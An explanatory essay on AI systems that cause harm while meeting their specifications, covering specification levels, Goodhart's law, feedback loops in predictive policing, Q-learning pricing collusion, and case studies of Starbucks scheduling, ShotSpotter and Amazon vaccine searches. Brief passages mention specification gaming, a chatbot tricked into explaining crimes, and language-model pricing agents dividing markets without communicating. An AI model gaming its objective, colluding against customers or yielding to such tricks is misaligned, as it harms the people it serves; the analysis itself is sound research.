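# Harms from AI Systems That Work as Specified: Unintended Side Effect, Malfunction or Design Choice

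## What it means for an AI system to meet its specification

Some AI systems cause unintended harm while working exactly as designed. Two standard examples come from social media and American health care. Social media companies rank posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, reply, share or keep watching, which is known as engagement-based ranking. Such feeds can spread outrage. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) found that Twitter's ranking showed people more emotionally charged posts hostile to their political opponents than a chronological feed did. In health care, a programme offering extra help chose patients with a score that predicted the cost of their care, as a proxy for medical need. The score passed over sicker patients on whom the health system had spent less.

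Neither case looks like a fault or an attack. Twitter's model was built to predict engagement, and people did spend more time on the site with it than when the site showed posts in date order. The health score was built to predict cost, and it did. No intruder had tampered with either system, and no user had used either maliciously. Whether the systems "worked" therefore depends on the standard used to judge them.

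### Three levels of specification

A specification states what a system is supposed to do, which can mean either what people wanted or what they built. In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind published a scheme that separates these meanings, and later work such as *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adopted its terms. The ideal specification is what the people responsible want from the system, whether or not they wrote it down. The design specification is the objective, rules and training signal they used to build it. The revealed specification is the objective that the system's behaviour shows it is pursuing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) nicknames the three levels wishes, blueprint and behaviour.

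*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) illustrates the levels with compulsory staff training. Senior managers want employees to understand some topic better, which is the ideal specification, so they require everyone to attend a session once a year, which is the design specification. Employees attend but mostly ignore the session. The scheme meets its design specification, and attendance may well be perfect, but it fails the ideal specification because the employees learn little. If the booking software instead lost half the invitations and half the staff never turned up, the scheme would miss its design specification too, and most people would say that something had broken. The feed and the health score resemble the first case, because they meet their design specifications but not the ideal ones.

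Machine learning makes this gap hard to avoid. Designers have to write down an objective function, a formula that scores how well the model is doing, and training adjusts the model to improve the score. Rudner and Toner imagine a robot that should carry a mug across a room quickly without breaking the mug or anything else. Its designers might reward it for keeping its distance from other objects and penalise it for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong place. That formula only approximates what the designers want, so the robot can follow it perfectly and still go wrong. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023) describes a self-driving car whose makers encode safe driving as always giving way, so the car may never make its turn at a busy junction.

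*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates specification, which defines the desired behaviour, from validation, which tests whether that definition meets the needs of "the user, developer, or society". A system can therefore meet its specification in every test and still fail validation.

One weakness of this scheme is that outsiders can seldom observe the ideal specification. When Rudner and Toner apply the levels to social media, they write that the ideal would "presumably" be to maximise engagement without radicalising some users, which is an inference about what the company wanted. If the company wanted engagement and did not care about radicalisation, its ideal and design specifications would match, leaving no gap to repair. Rudner and Toner allow for this, noting that a well-specified objective can still do harm if the designer is malicious or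 indifferent.

The revealed specification is also hard to determine. *Goal Misgeneralization* points out that, on its definition of a goal, a system has no single revealed objective, because the objective depends on the environment. As long as outrage and engagement rise together, a feed's behaviour fits "maximise engagement" and "maximise outrage" about equally well. Telling these objectives apart would require examining the code and the training signal, or finding circumstances in which outrage and engagement diverge.

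### Misuse, malfunction, side effect and proxy

Misuse means using a system to do harm, against its developer's intentions. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a hacker who uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure.

Strictly, a malfunction is behaviour that departs from the design specification, but many official documents use the word more loosely. According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report tied malfunctions to "unintended harm" and listed bias among them, alongside unreliability and loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) keeps malfunctions as one of its three headings, with malicious use and systemic risks. The health score malfunctioned only in the loose sense, because its results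 were biased but it predicted the quantity its designers had chosen. The strict sense is more useful for cases like these because it separates a broken system from a working one with a bad target.

A side effect is something a system causes while pursuing its objective that is not part of that objective. If a robot's objective is to deliver a mug and includes no term for the vase on the table, a route that smashes the vase scores as well as one that avoids it. Side effects differ from what Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective without achieving the intended outcome, like a student who copies homework instead of learning from it. The broken vase is not a case of specification gaming because the robot still delivers the mug as intended.

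A proxy is a measurable quantity that designers use in place of the thing that matters. They rarely have an alternative. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that a platform's broad goal of keeping users entertained does not determine which post to show to which person at a given moment, so the platform needs something it can count. Amazon used a proxy when it built a tool to rate job applicants. According to Rudner and Toner, the company wanted high ratings for strong candidates and trained the tool on the résumés of people it had hired before. The tool learned to favour similar résumés and marked down ones containing phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

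The two standard cases differ in whether the system served its intended purpose. The health programme was meant to help the sickest patients, but its proxy led it to miss some of them. The social media company may have got what it wanted, with outrage as a side effect that affects users and everyone else. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) complicates this contrast, because it describes engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values that users say they hold, and a feed meant to serve those values would also fall short of its purpose.

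### Unintended and unanticipated

People often call such harms "unintended consequences", a phrase that conflates unintended (not aimed at) with unanticipated (not foreseen). A dentist, for example, does not intend the pain of drilling but does foresee it.

The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about the second idea. His 1936 essay bore the title "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", and it asked what stops people from foreseeing the results of what they do. Parvin and Pollock (2020), in *Unintended by Design*, recount three of the obstacles he described, and each has a plausible counterpart in AI:

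- Ignorance covers cases where the outcome is uncertain or too many factors are in play. Rudner and Toner worry most about bad specifications of this kind, whose effects emerge only over long periods or once a system runs at large scale, where no test before launch would catch them.
- Error includes the assumption that what worked before will work again. Amazon's reliance on its past hiring fits the description.
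- The "imperious immediacy of interest" is Merton's name for a concern with the immediate, foreseen result so strong that it crowds out thought about any other. Starbucks used scheduling software that matched shifts to predicted store traffic. The software saved money, and it left workers with schedules that changed at short notice and weekly hours that swung widely. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, thinks it unlikely that the company meant to cause them hardship.

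Later writers replaced Merton's "unanticipated" with "unintended" and treated the two as synonyms. Frank de Zwart, a policy scholar, argued in 2015 that this was a mistake, because calling a result unintended then implies that nobody saw it coming, and harms that people foresaw and accepted are overlooked. He thought the confusion was convenient for academics, who could assume that policymakers were ignorant of a policy's bad effects and then write papers revealing them. Policymakers often know the risks. Explaining why they go ahead anyway is harder and, in de Zwart's view, more important.

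Definitions in AI safety blur the same distinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined accidents in machine learning as "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from poor design, which leaves out foresight. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) describes specification problems as cases where a system meets its literal goals and causes harms that the designer "did not anticipate or intend". The "or" can be read to include a harm that the designer fully expected but did not intend.

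Harm can be intended or unintended, and foreseen or unforeseen, which gives four combinations. Apps that generate fake sexual images of real people without their consent cause harm that is both intended and foreseen. The harm from Amazon's résumé tool was probably neither, since the company's engineers noticed its bias against women only after several months of work.

Harm can also be unintended but foreseen. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that a Facebook research team warned the company in 2018 that its algorithms exploited people's attraction to divisiveness. The warning is not evidence that Facebook wanted division, but after receiving it the company could hardly call the effect unanticipated. A harm may therefore change from unforeseen to foreseen after launch, even if the system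 stays the same.

The remaining combination, intended but unforeseen, arises easily when several people are involved, because one person can intend a result that another did not foresee. A single person can hardly aim at a result without having it in mind. Hoffmann describes antisemitic groups that labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller", so that Google's image search returned the ovens to anyone who typed the phrase. The groups intended this result, but the engineers who wrote the matching algorithm had presumably not foreseen it. Any claim about what was intended or foreseen therefore needs to identify whose intention or foresight is meant.

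The four combinations are also not sharply separated. Hoffmann treats intent as a spectrum from accident to deliberate harm, with a good deal of negligence and some reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm in between.

### Why the label matters

Much of the argument over these categories centers on incident databases, public collections of reports of events in which AI systems are implicated in harm. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which launched in November 2020 and held more than 1,200 incidents by the time of Hoffmann's report. Booth (2026), a reporter at *Time*, noted that the ten months to October 2025 had already brought it more incidents than all of 2024. Definitions of an incident vary. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that the AI Incident Database accepts near misses, whereas the definition from the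 OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, requires actual harm.

A taxonomy is a set of categories for sorting records of AI incidents. Some taxonomies sort by cause, for instance by whether a human or an AI system was responsible and whether the act was intentional. Others sort by the resulting harm, such as injury or financial loss. The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same event differently.

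Harm from AI systems that work as specified is hard to capture in the database, which relies on journalism. Hoffmann suspects that it under-represents less spectacular cases. A gradual coarsening of political debate, for example, may never produce a specific event for anyone to report.

The label given to an incident affects who is expected to act. If it counts as misuse, the natural response is to restrict access and watch for bad actors. If it counts as a malfunction, developers should test more thoroughly. Neither remedy would have helped Starbucks workers, because the software was neither broken nor under attack. For such cases, Hoffmann recommends assessing a system's likely effects before deployment and consulting the people it will affect, which places responsibility on the organisation that deploys the system as well as the one that built it. Shah and colleagues add a category of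 structural risk, which covers harm from incentives and interactions among many actors that no change to one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would have prevented. They consider this risk much harder for a developer to address, since it often calls for new norms or institutions.

There are four competing views on how to classify harms like those caused by the feed and the health score. On the first, they are a separate kind of unintended harm that arises when a working system is used in an unsuitable setting. Hoffmann calls this integration harm. On the second, a specification that leads to such harm is itself a failure, even if the system follows it faithfully. Critics such as Parvin and Pollock attribute the harm to design choices that the makers could have made differently and should answer for. Others would stop classifying harms by intent.

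## How optimizing an incomplete target causes harm

When a system optimises an incomplete target, the choice of target is sometimes enough to cause harm. In other cases the harm also depends on how a market, a police force or a rival's software responds.

### Values the objective leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when it becomes counterproductive to optimise an objective that covers only some of what people value. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point one attribute can grow only if another shrinks. The person gives a machine an objective that rewards only some of these attributes, and the machine increases that objective step by step for as long as it can.

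Suppose people value two things, a and b. The true value of the world is ln(1 + a) + ln(1 + b), so each extra unit of a or b adds less than the one before. The sum a + b cannot exceed 10. The world starts at a = 3 and b = 5, with a true value of 3.18. The machine's objective is a alone.

- At the start, two units of resource are idle. The machine spends them on a, which reaches 5, and the true value rises to 3.58, the highest possible.
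- Any further increase in a must now come out of b. When a reaches about 8.5, the true value is back where it began.
- The machine stops at a = 10 and b = 0, where the true value is 2.40.

The objective rose throughout, from 3 to 10. An early check would have shown the true value rising too.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could still give up a little of it for something the objective rewards. The damage may still be limited. In the example, b cannot go below zero, so the damage stops at 2.40.

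The paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any chosen level of value, however low, the set of possible states of the world that are at least that good must be compact, which loosely means that a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Under those conditions, optimising any fixed objective that omits an attribute and always rewards more of the others will eventually push the true value down to the chosen level or below, whichever algorithm is used. If b in the example could fall to −0.99, the machine would push it there and the true value would end at −2.12.

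Diminishing returns are enough to make the set compact if the attributes contribute separately to value and to resource use, and if increasing any attribute always takes more than a negligible amount of resources. The result is worrying because these conditions are fairly ordinary.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider content recommendation perhaps the clearest real case. They model a feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designer rewards only revenue and engagement quality, because diversity is difficult to measure and well-being extremely difficult. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls, and the same happens whichever two attributes the designer rewards. The numbers are invented, so the model shows how a feed could do harm, but not how much harm any real feed has done.

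The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the objective, whereas companies revise theirs often. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revision can help if the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly enough. A person can then keep gaining by repeatedly pointing it at the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resource. In the example, that means targeting *a* until it reaches 5 and then stopping. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places their paper among proposals to limit how hard a system optimises. The person in the model, however, can see every attribute at each revision, including the omitted ones. A company that cannot measure community well-being, and left it out of its objective for that reason, would not know when to stop.

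### Selecting on an imperfect measure

An objective can also go wrong because it measures the right thing inaccurately. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for control purposes. People usually quote Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

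*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The simplest, regressional Goodhart, requires only random error. Suppose applicants' true ability averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and a test adds random error with the same standard deviation, both following bell curves. Half the variation in scores is then error, so an applicant who scores 80 has an expected ability of 65, and one who scores 90 has an expected ability of 70. The higher the employer sets the cutoff, the more the scores overstate the ability of those who pass. Their expected ability is still above average, so the test remains useful.

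Extremal Goodhart is more dangerous than regressional Goodhart. It occurs when selection reaches a range where the usual relation between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Imagine a site with 100 posts. For 95 of them, predicted engagement equals the post's value to readers, and these values are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The other five are misleading posts with a predicted engagement of 11 and a value to readers of −10. Showing the 50 posts with the highest predicted engagement raises the average value from 4.25 to about 5.9, but showing only the top five lowers it to −10. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

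In causal Goodhart, acting on the measure breaks its link to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical case in which longer answers from a language model tend to be better because informative answers are longer. Training that rewards length would then produce longer answers that are no more informative. Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the story, possibly a legend, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people began breeding cobras.

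The harm from selecting high-scoring options depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model the measure as the goal plus an error. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation merely stops helping and strong when it makes the goal worse. If the errors follow a bell curve, the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options falls towards zero very slowly as selection becomes stricter. If large errors are common enough, and more common than equally extreme values of the goal, the correlation can turn negative. If extreme values of the goal are more common than equally large errors, optimisation stays useful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this benign Goodhart.

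How narrowly a measure can be used to select options depends heavily on how its errors are distributed. Suppose a measure correlates with the goal at 0.99. If its errors are heavy-tailed, selecting anything narrower than the top 14% can be counterproductive, according to El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb. If its errors follow a bell curve, their formula implies that the measure remains useful down to about one option in 50 billion. A feed that picks a handful of posts from thousands selects far more narrowly than the top 14%, so a good overall correlation gives little assurance unless someone has also checked the extreme cases.

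Those calculations assume that the errors are unrelated to the goal or to who is being measured. The health programme's score broke this assumption because its errors depended on past spending. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when the size of the errors depends on the goal itself, maximising the measure can do unlimited damage in the worst case.

### Costs that other buyers set

For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Lambrecht and Tucker worked with a small website that advertised information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The website ran the same Facebook advertisement in 191 countries, targeting men and women aged 18 and over. Facebook showed it about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women. The gap was proportionally widest among people aged 35 to 44, with 412,457 showings to men and 283,596 to women.

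Lambrecht and Tucker tested several explanations for the gap. Women who saw the advertisement clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% against 0.131%), which suggests the algorithm had not learned that women were less interested. Usage data suggested that women spent more time on Facebook than men, so too little time on the site does not explain the gap either. The gap was also unrelated to the World Bank's measures of women's education, employment and legal equality in each country, although one might expect a relationship if the algorithm had learned local prejudice.

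They think price is the most likely explanation. Advertisers compete in an automatic auction each time a user loads a page, and across the world they bid more to reach women, especially younger women. Data from an online retailer suggested that this was because women who clicked on its advertisements were more likely than men to buy. The careers website had set one maximum bid for everybody, at first 20 cents a click, so shops selling household goods could outbid it for women. Its advertisement could therefore reach fewer women even if neither the website nor those shops had any view about who should become an engineer.

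The evidence for this last step is indirect. Facebook does not disclose how its auction works, so Lambrecht and Tucker relied on the bids it recommended to advertisers for each group. The website paid almost exactly the same per click for men and women, about 12 cents. This seems to contradict their explanation, but a cap on bids could produce the same result. For example, if rivals bid above the cap in half the auctions for women and a third of those for men, the website would lose more of the auctions for women, but the ones it won could cost about the same for both sexes.

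Lambrecht and Tucker report that men also saw more of the advertisement on three other platforms. Marginal Revolution's *They modeled this* (2021) quotes less uniform figures. On Google the advertisement appeared about 38,000 times to men and 29,000 times to women, but on Twitter women saw it more often (66,000 times against 52,000), and their views cost more. The price difference seems more consistent across platforms than the difference in exposure. Tucker argues in Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* that the same economics would apply to advertisements for housing, insurance and health care.

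Lambrecht and Tucker tried to even out the audience by running separate campaigns for men and women. The platform refused the advertisement because US federal anti-discrimination law does not allow employers to target a job advertisement at one sex.

### Decisions that produce their own data

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied PredPol, which police in Los Angeles and other American cities were using at the time. Officers go where the software predicts the most crime, and the crimes they find there are added to the records used for the next prediction. Crimes they would have found elsewhere never enter the data unless a resident reports them.

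A small difference between areas can then grow. Suppose officers find a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. If the police divide their time equally, B accounts for 52.4% of the recorded crime, which is its correct share. If they then divide their time according to those records, B accounts for 54.8% of the next batch. After they have done this 25 times, always using the latest records, B receives more than 90% of the visits, even though nobody has entered a false record and crime in the two areas has not changed.

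Ensign and colleagues prove a similar result for a model that uses all its past records. They represent the records as coloured balls in an urn. The police draw a ball to decide which area to visit, put it back, and add another of the same colour if they find a crime. If the areas' crime rates are 10% and 11%, the model eventually sends everyone to the area with the higher rate, with probability 1. If the rates are equal, the long-run split depends on chance and the initial records, so it doesn't reveal that the areas are alike.

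Ensign and colleagues also ran the model on data from Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. Dividing officers between the two areas with the most recorded incidents according to the estimated rates would send 56.7% to the first, but the model sent all of them there. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it, even under the generous assumption that reports matched the true rate.

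As a remedy, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that officers discover, in proportion to how often the police visit the area. If 90% of visits go to one area, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes that officers find there. In simulations, this brought PredPol's predictions close to the right proportions, although they remained noisy. The correction worked without changing PredPol's code, which is good evidence that the problem is the loop between predictions and records. These results come from a mathematical model and simulations, and the researchers did not measure what happened in a city that used the software.

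### Several systems reacting to one another

Companies increasingly use software to set prices. By 2015, more than a third of the sellers in a sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon items had automated their pricing. Each program is designed to earn as much as possible for its owner, which should push prices down in a competitive market.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested this by letting pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from charging each price in each situation. After every round, the program updates one entry:

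Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation (the prices both firms charged in the last round), a is the price chosen and π is the resulting profit. The last term is the program's current estimate of the best profit it can earn from the new situation, s′. The number α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The program usually picks the price with the highest entry and sometimes tries one at random, less often as time goes on. The rule has no term for cooperation, and the programs could communicate only through their prices.

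Calvano and colleagues scored the results on a scale where 0 is the profit firms make under competition and 1 is the profit they would make by acting as a monopoly. Two competing programs scored between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of settings. With three firms the score was 0.64, and with four it was 0.56.

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to find the better strategy of undercutting. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both then climbed back to the old price, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money for the firm that made it in more than 95% of cases. When the programs had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish a cut, they priced close to the competitive level. The programs had evidently learned a strategy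 of rewards and punishments that kept high prices stable. This strategy served their owners well, but customers paid more because neither program's objective included their interests.

This may not happen readily in real markets. The programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, which could take years even at a few minutes a round, although prices began to rise much earlier. Their strategies were also specific to the partner they had trained with. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new opponents, the score fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. It then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

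*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) cites growing evidence that pricing algorithms can raise prices in practice, including a study of American rental housing by Calder-Wang and Kim. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) lists studies of German petrol stations and online retail. But high prices can arise without any strategy of punishing competitors. A program that ignores its competitors when it estimates demand will underestimate how readily customers leave, and will therefore charge too much. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) uses "algorithmic collusion" broadly enough to cover independent programs that merely charge high prices, whereas Calvano and colleagues reserve "collusion" for prices sustained by rewards and punishments. Customers pay too much in both cases, but a firm would lose by cutting its price only if rewards and punishments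 sustain the high prices.

Language models may remove the obstacle of slow learning because, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out, they are already trained and can work in many markets from written instructions. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which simulated firms run by language models divided up markets for several goods without communicating directly. It also reports a 2026 result by Affonso, in which platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping assistants. Competition law is hard to apply in all of these cases because it mostly targets explicit agreements.

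### What a test of the system alone would detect

Most pre-launch tests compare a system's output with its objective or with a fixed set of past data. Every system in this section could pass such a test, so whether testing helps depends on what else the testers measure and whether the harm can arise during the test.

Omitted values and random error are the easiest to find. Testers can make the system optimize strongly, record things the objective ignores, and compare the top-scoring options with a better measure of the goal. They have to check the top-scoring options separately. In the example of the 100 posts, engagement and value have a correlation of about 0.28 across the whole set, so testers who checked only the overall correlation would miss the five posts that cause the harm. This approach fails for values that nobody can measure and for harms that appear only in conditions absent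 from the test data.

No test of the delivery algorithm alone would have revealed the advertising result, because the result depended on what other advertisers were bidding that week. Publishing the code would not have helped either. Lambrecht and Tucker argue that an inspector would probably have found an algorithm for keeping advertisers' costs down and seen nothing wrong with it. A small live trial that counted men and women separately revealed the problem, so a problem discovered "only after deployment" can still be discovered early.

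Tests on fixed data cannot detect feedback, because the system's decisions cannot change existing records. El-Mhamdi and Hoang make the same criticism of how companies test recommendation algorithms, and show in a simple simulation that a recommender that alters its user's preferences can produce the strong form of Goodhart's law. Testers can catch such loops in advance if they simulate how people respond to the system as well as the system itself, as Ensign and colleagues did. The accuracy of these simulations depends on their assumptions about how police or users behave.

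Collusive pricing requires at least two programs that adapt to each other, so a firm that tests its own program against fixed competitor prices will not detect it. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition agencies could demand the programs from all the suspected firms and run them in a close copy of the market. A firm cannot normally run this test before launch, because it does not have its rivals' programs.

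## The view that this is a separate kind of unintended harm

In the first of the four views, integration harm is a separate category. Hoffmann sets out this view in an October 2025 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Hoffmann traced the events that led from each system's deployment to the harm in more than 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, then grouped the recurring patterns into six mechanisms.

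| Intent | Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Harm by design | Developers build the system to do harm | Autonomous weapons |
| Intentional | Misuse | Users do harm with it against the developer's intentions | Users of the forum 4chan cloned celebrities' voices to produce hateful speech |
| Intentional | Attack | Attackers change how the system behaves | Users trick a chatbot into explaining how to commit crimes |
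| Unintentional | AI failure | The system makes errors, malfunctions or gives biased results | Software in Arkansas miscalculated home-care hours for more than 19% of the disabled people in a programme |
| Unintentional | Failure of human oversight | The people checking the system do not catch or overrule its mistakes | Voice software flagged 97% of recordings from an English test for UK visas, and reviewers still ruled more than half of those invalid |
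| Unintentional | Integration harm | Deploying a working system has a harmful side effect | Shift scheduling at Starbucks |

In integration harm, the system functions as intended, and nobody intends harm, attacks the system or misuses it. Hoffmann describes the trigger as "the deployment of an otherwise functional system in a mismatched context". Harm by design also follows directly from using the system, but that harm is intended.

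CSET's earlier framework had no obvious place for such cases. It described unintentional harm as coming from a system that "behaves unexpectedly or produces unforeseen outcomes", usually because the data, users or conditions differed from those its developers built it for. Software that matched Starbucks staffing exactly to customer numbers would fit that description poorly, even if the staff were worse off.

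"Functions as intended" is ambiguous because it could refer to the design specification or the ideal one. The health programme's score met its design specification, so the harm it caused looks like integration harm. But Hoffmann also counts biased output as an AI failure, and the score could equally be classed as one.

### Vaccine searches on Amazon

Amazon's search and recommendation software is supposed to show customers popular and relevant products. In *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*, Juneja and Mitra (2021) examined what it showed people who searched for vaccines. They ran 48 searches a day for 15 days without logging in, sorted the results five ways, and collected 36,000 of them. About 10.5% promoted health misinformation and 9.0% debunked it. Misinformation also ranked higher than products that debunked it, especially when the researchers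 sorted by customer reviews or lowest price.

None of this requires a fault. A list of books sorted by price is correct if the prices are in order, regardless of the books' content. Juneja and Mitra point out that people still measure the quality of search results by relevance and leave users to work out what is credible.

The researchers also had bots build up a week of browsing history. Accounts that clicked on misleading products received more misinformation in their recommendations. Oddly, clicking on such a product put more misinformation on an account's homepage than adding it to the basket did.

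The harm fell on customers who wanted health information, and perhaps on people around them if some customers then refused a vaccine. The audit recorded only what Amazon displayed, so it cannot show whether anyone believed the products' claims or acted on them.

### Shift scheduling at Starbucks

Starbucks used scheduling software from a company called Kronos. According to The New York Times' *Working Anything but 9 to 5* (2014), the software used sales patterns and other data to work out which of the chain's 130,000 baristas each store needed, and exactly when, so that stores could cut labour costs.

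The scheduling harmed baristas and their families. Jannette Navarro, a 22-year-old single mother in San Diego who earned $9 an hour, rarely learned her schedule more than three days before the working week began. Over one holiday weekend she was scheduled to work until 11 p.m. on Friday, then start at 4 a.m. on Saturday and 5 a.m. on Sunday. She had put her degree on hold because she could not commit to classes.

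Parents, child care providers and policy experts told the newspaper that such software was shifting some of the uncertainty of doing business from companies to families. Companies with fixed shifts pay for idle staff when there are few customers. They can avoid this by matching shifts to demand, but workers' hours and pay then become unpredictable.

### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones on streetlights and buildings. Software picks out sounds that may be gunfire and works out where they came from. An analyst at the company checks each alert, and the police then send officers. The system is specified to detect gunfire and locate it quickly. Chicago installed it in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018.

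The alerts led to about 70 dispatches a day. Chicago gives them the same priority as urgent 911 calls, and the same officers respond to both. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2026) used the staggered rollout to compare changes in districts that received the system with changes in districts that did not have it. When people called about something other than gunfire, dispatchers took 22% longer to send an officer, officers arrived 13% later, and the chance of an arrest fell by 9%.

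In an earlier draft, Topper and Ferrazares (2024) estimated delays of about one minute before dispatch and two before arrival. Only about 3% of urgent calls led to an arrest in the first place, so a 9% fall means roughly three fewer arrests per thousand calls. Delays were longer on days when fewer officers were on duty, which suggests that the alerts were taking up officers' time. They also found little evidence that ShotSpotter reduced gun violence. The delays still appeared in most of their checks, but not when they excluded the districts that never received the system. Arrival times were missing for about 45% of calls.

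The City of Chicago stopped using ShotSpotter on 22 September 2024. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that response times for urgent calls then fell by 4.2 minutes in areas that had sensors, about twice the drop elsewhere. *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*, published by ShotSpotter's maker, SoundThinking, replies that these figures do not show that ending ShotSpotter caused the improvement, partly because they exclude calls about gunshots. Excluding those calls is reasonable if the aim is to measure how response times changed for people who called about other emergencies. A bigger weakness is that all the sensors were switched off at once, so anything else that changed in those neighbourhoods at the same time could have contributed to the improvement.

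Some people would dispute that ShotSpotter works at all. The AI Incident Database's entry is titled *Police Departments Reported ShotSpotter as Unreliable and Wasteful*. Chicago's inspector general found evidence of a gun crime in only 9.1% of dispatches, according to The Hill's *ShotSpotter technology does little stop gun crime*. Some of the others may have been responses to real gunfire, since the shooter can leave before the police arrive, but false alarms may account for part of the delay.

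Better accuracy would not have solved the problem. Topper and Ferrazares cite an estimate that residents report only about 12% of gunfire. Even a perfect detector would send officers to many shootings that nobody had reported, and those officers would be unavailable for other calls.

### Why the remedy differs

The main argument for a separate category is that the usual remedies for misuse and malfunction would have done little in these three cases. A more accurate forecast of customer numbers would have let Starbucks match staffing to demand more closely, which might have made shifts even more erratic. Rules aimed at the most capable models would also not cover these systems, because each does one narrow job.

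Hoffmann's remedy is an algorithmic impact assessment, which an organisation carries out before it commits to a system. Assessors study the particular use and setting and consult the people the system will affect. The organisation can then change the design, add safeguards or drop the plan. Hoffmann recommends a separate assessment for each use and gives the fundamental rights impact assessment in the EU's AI Act as an example.

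In Chicago, an assessment could have started by calculating how much police time ShotSpotter alerts would take. An investigation takes about 20 minutes and occupies 3.35 officers on average. At 70 alerts a day, that comes to about 78 hours of officers' time, close to the 75 that Topper and Ferrazares report. With a rough forecast of the number of alerts, the city could have worked this out in advance, then hired more officers or given the alerts a lower priority. Topper and Ferrazares advise police departments to check their capacity before adopting this kind of technology. At Starbucks, talking to a few baristas would probably have revealed the problem.

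Amazon is a harder case because assessors would have to guess which of the many possible search topics might turn up dangerous advice. Hoffmann acknowledges that people often overlook integration harm because the effects of deployment are hard to anticipate. The brief also gives no example of an assessment that prevented such harm, so the case for this remedy rests only on how well it fits the problem.

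### What a broader category loses

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of 1,612 risks taken from 65 existing classifications, has no equivalent of integration harm. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) use a causal taxonomy that sorts risks by what causes them, whether they are intentional, and whether they arise before or after deployment. A risk is intentional if it comes from "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal" and unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. They coded 34% of the risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional. For the other 31%, the original source did not make the intent clear.

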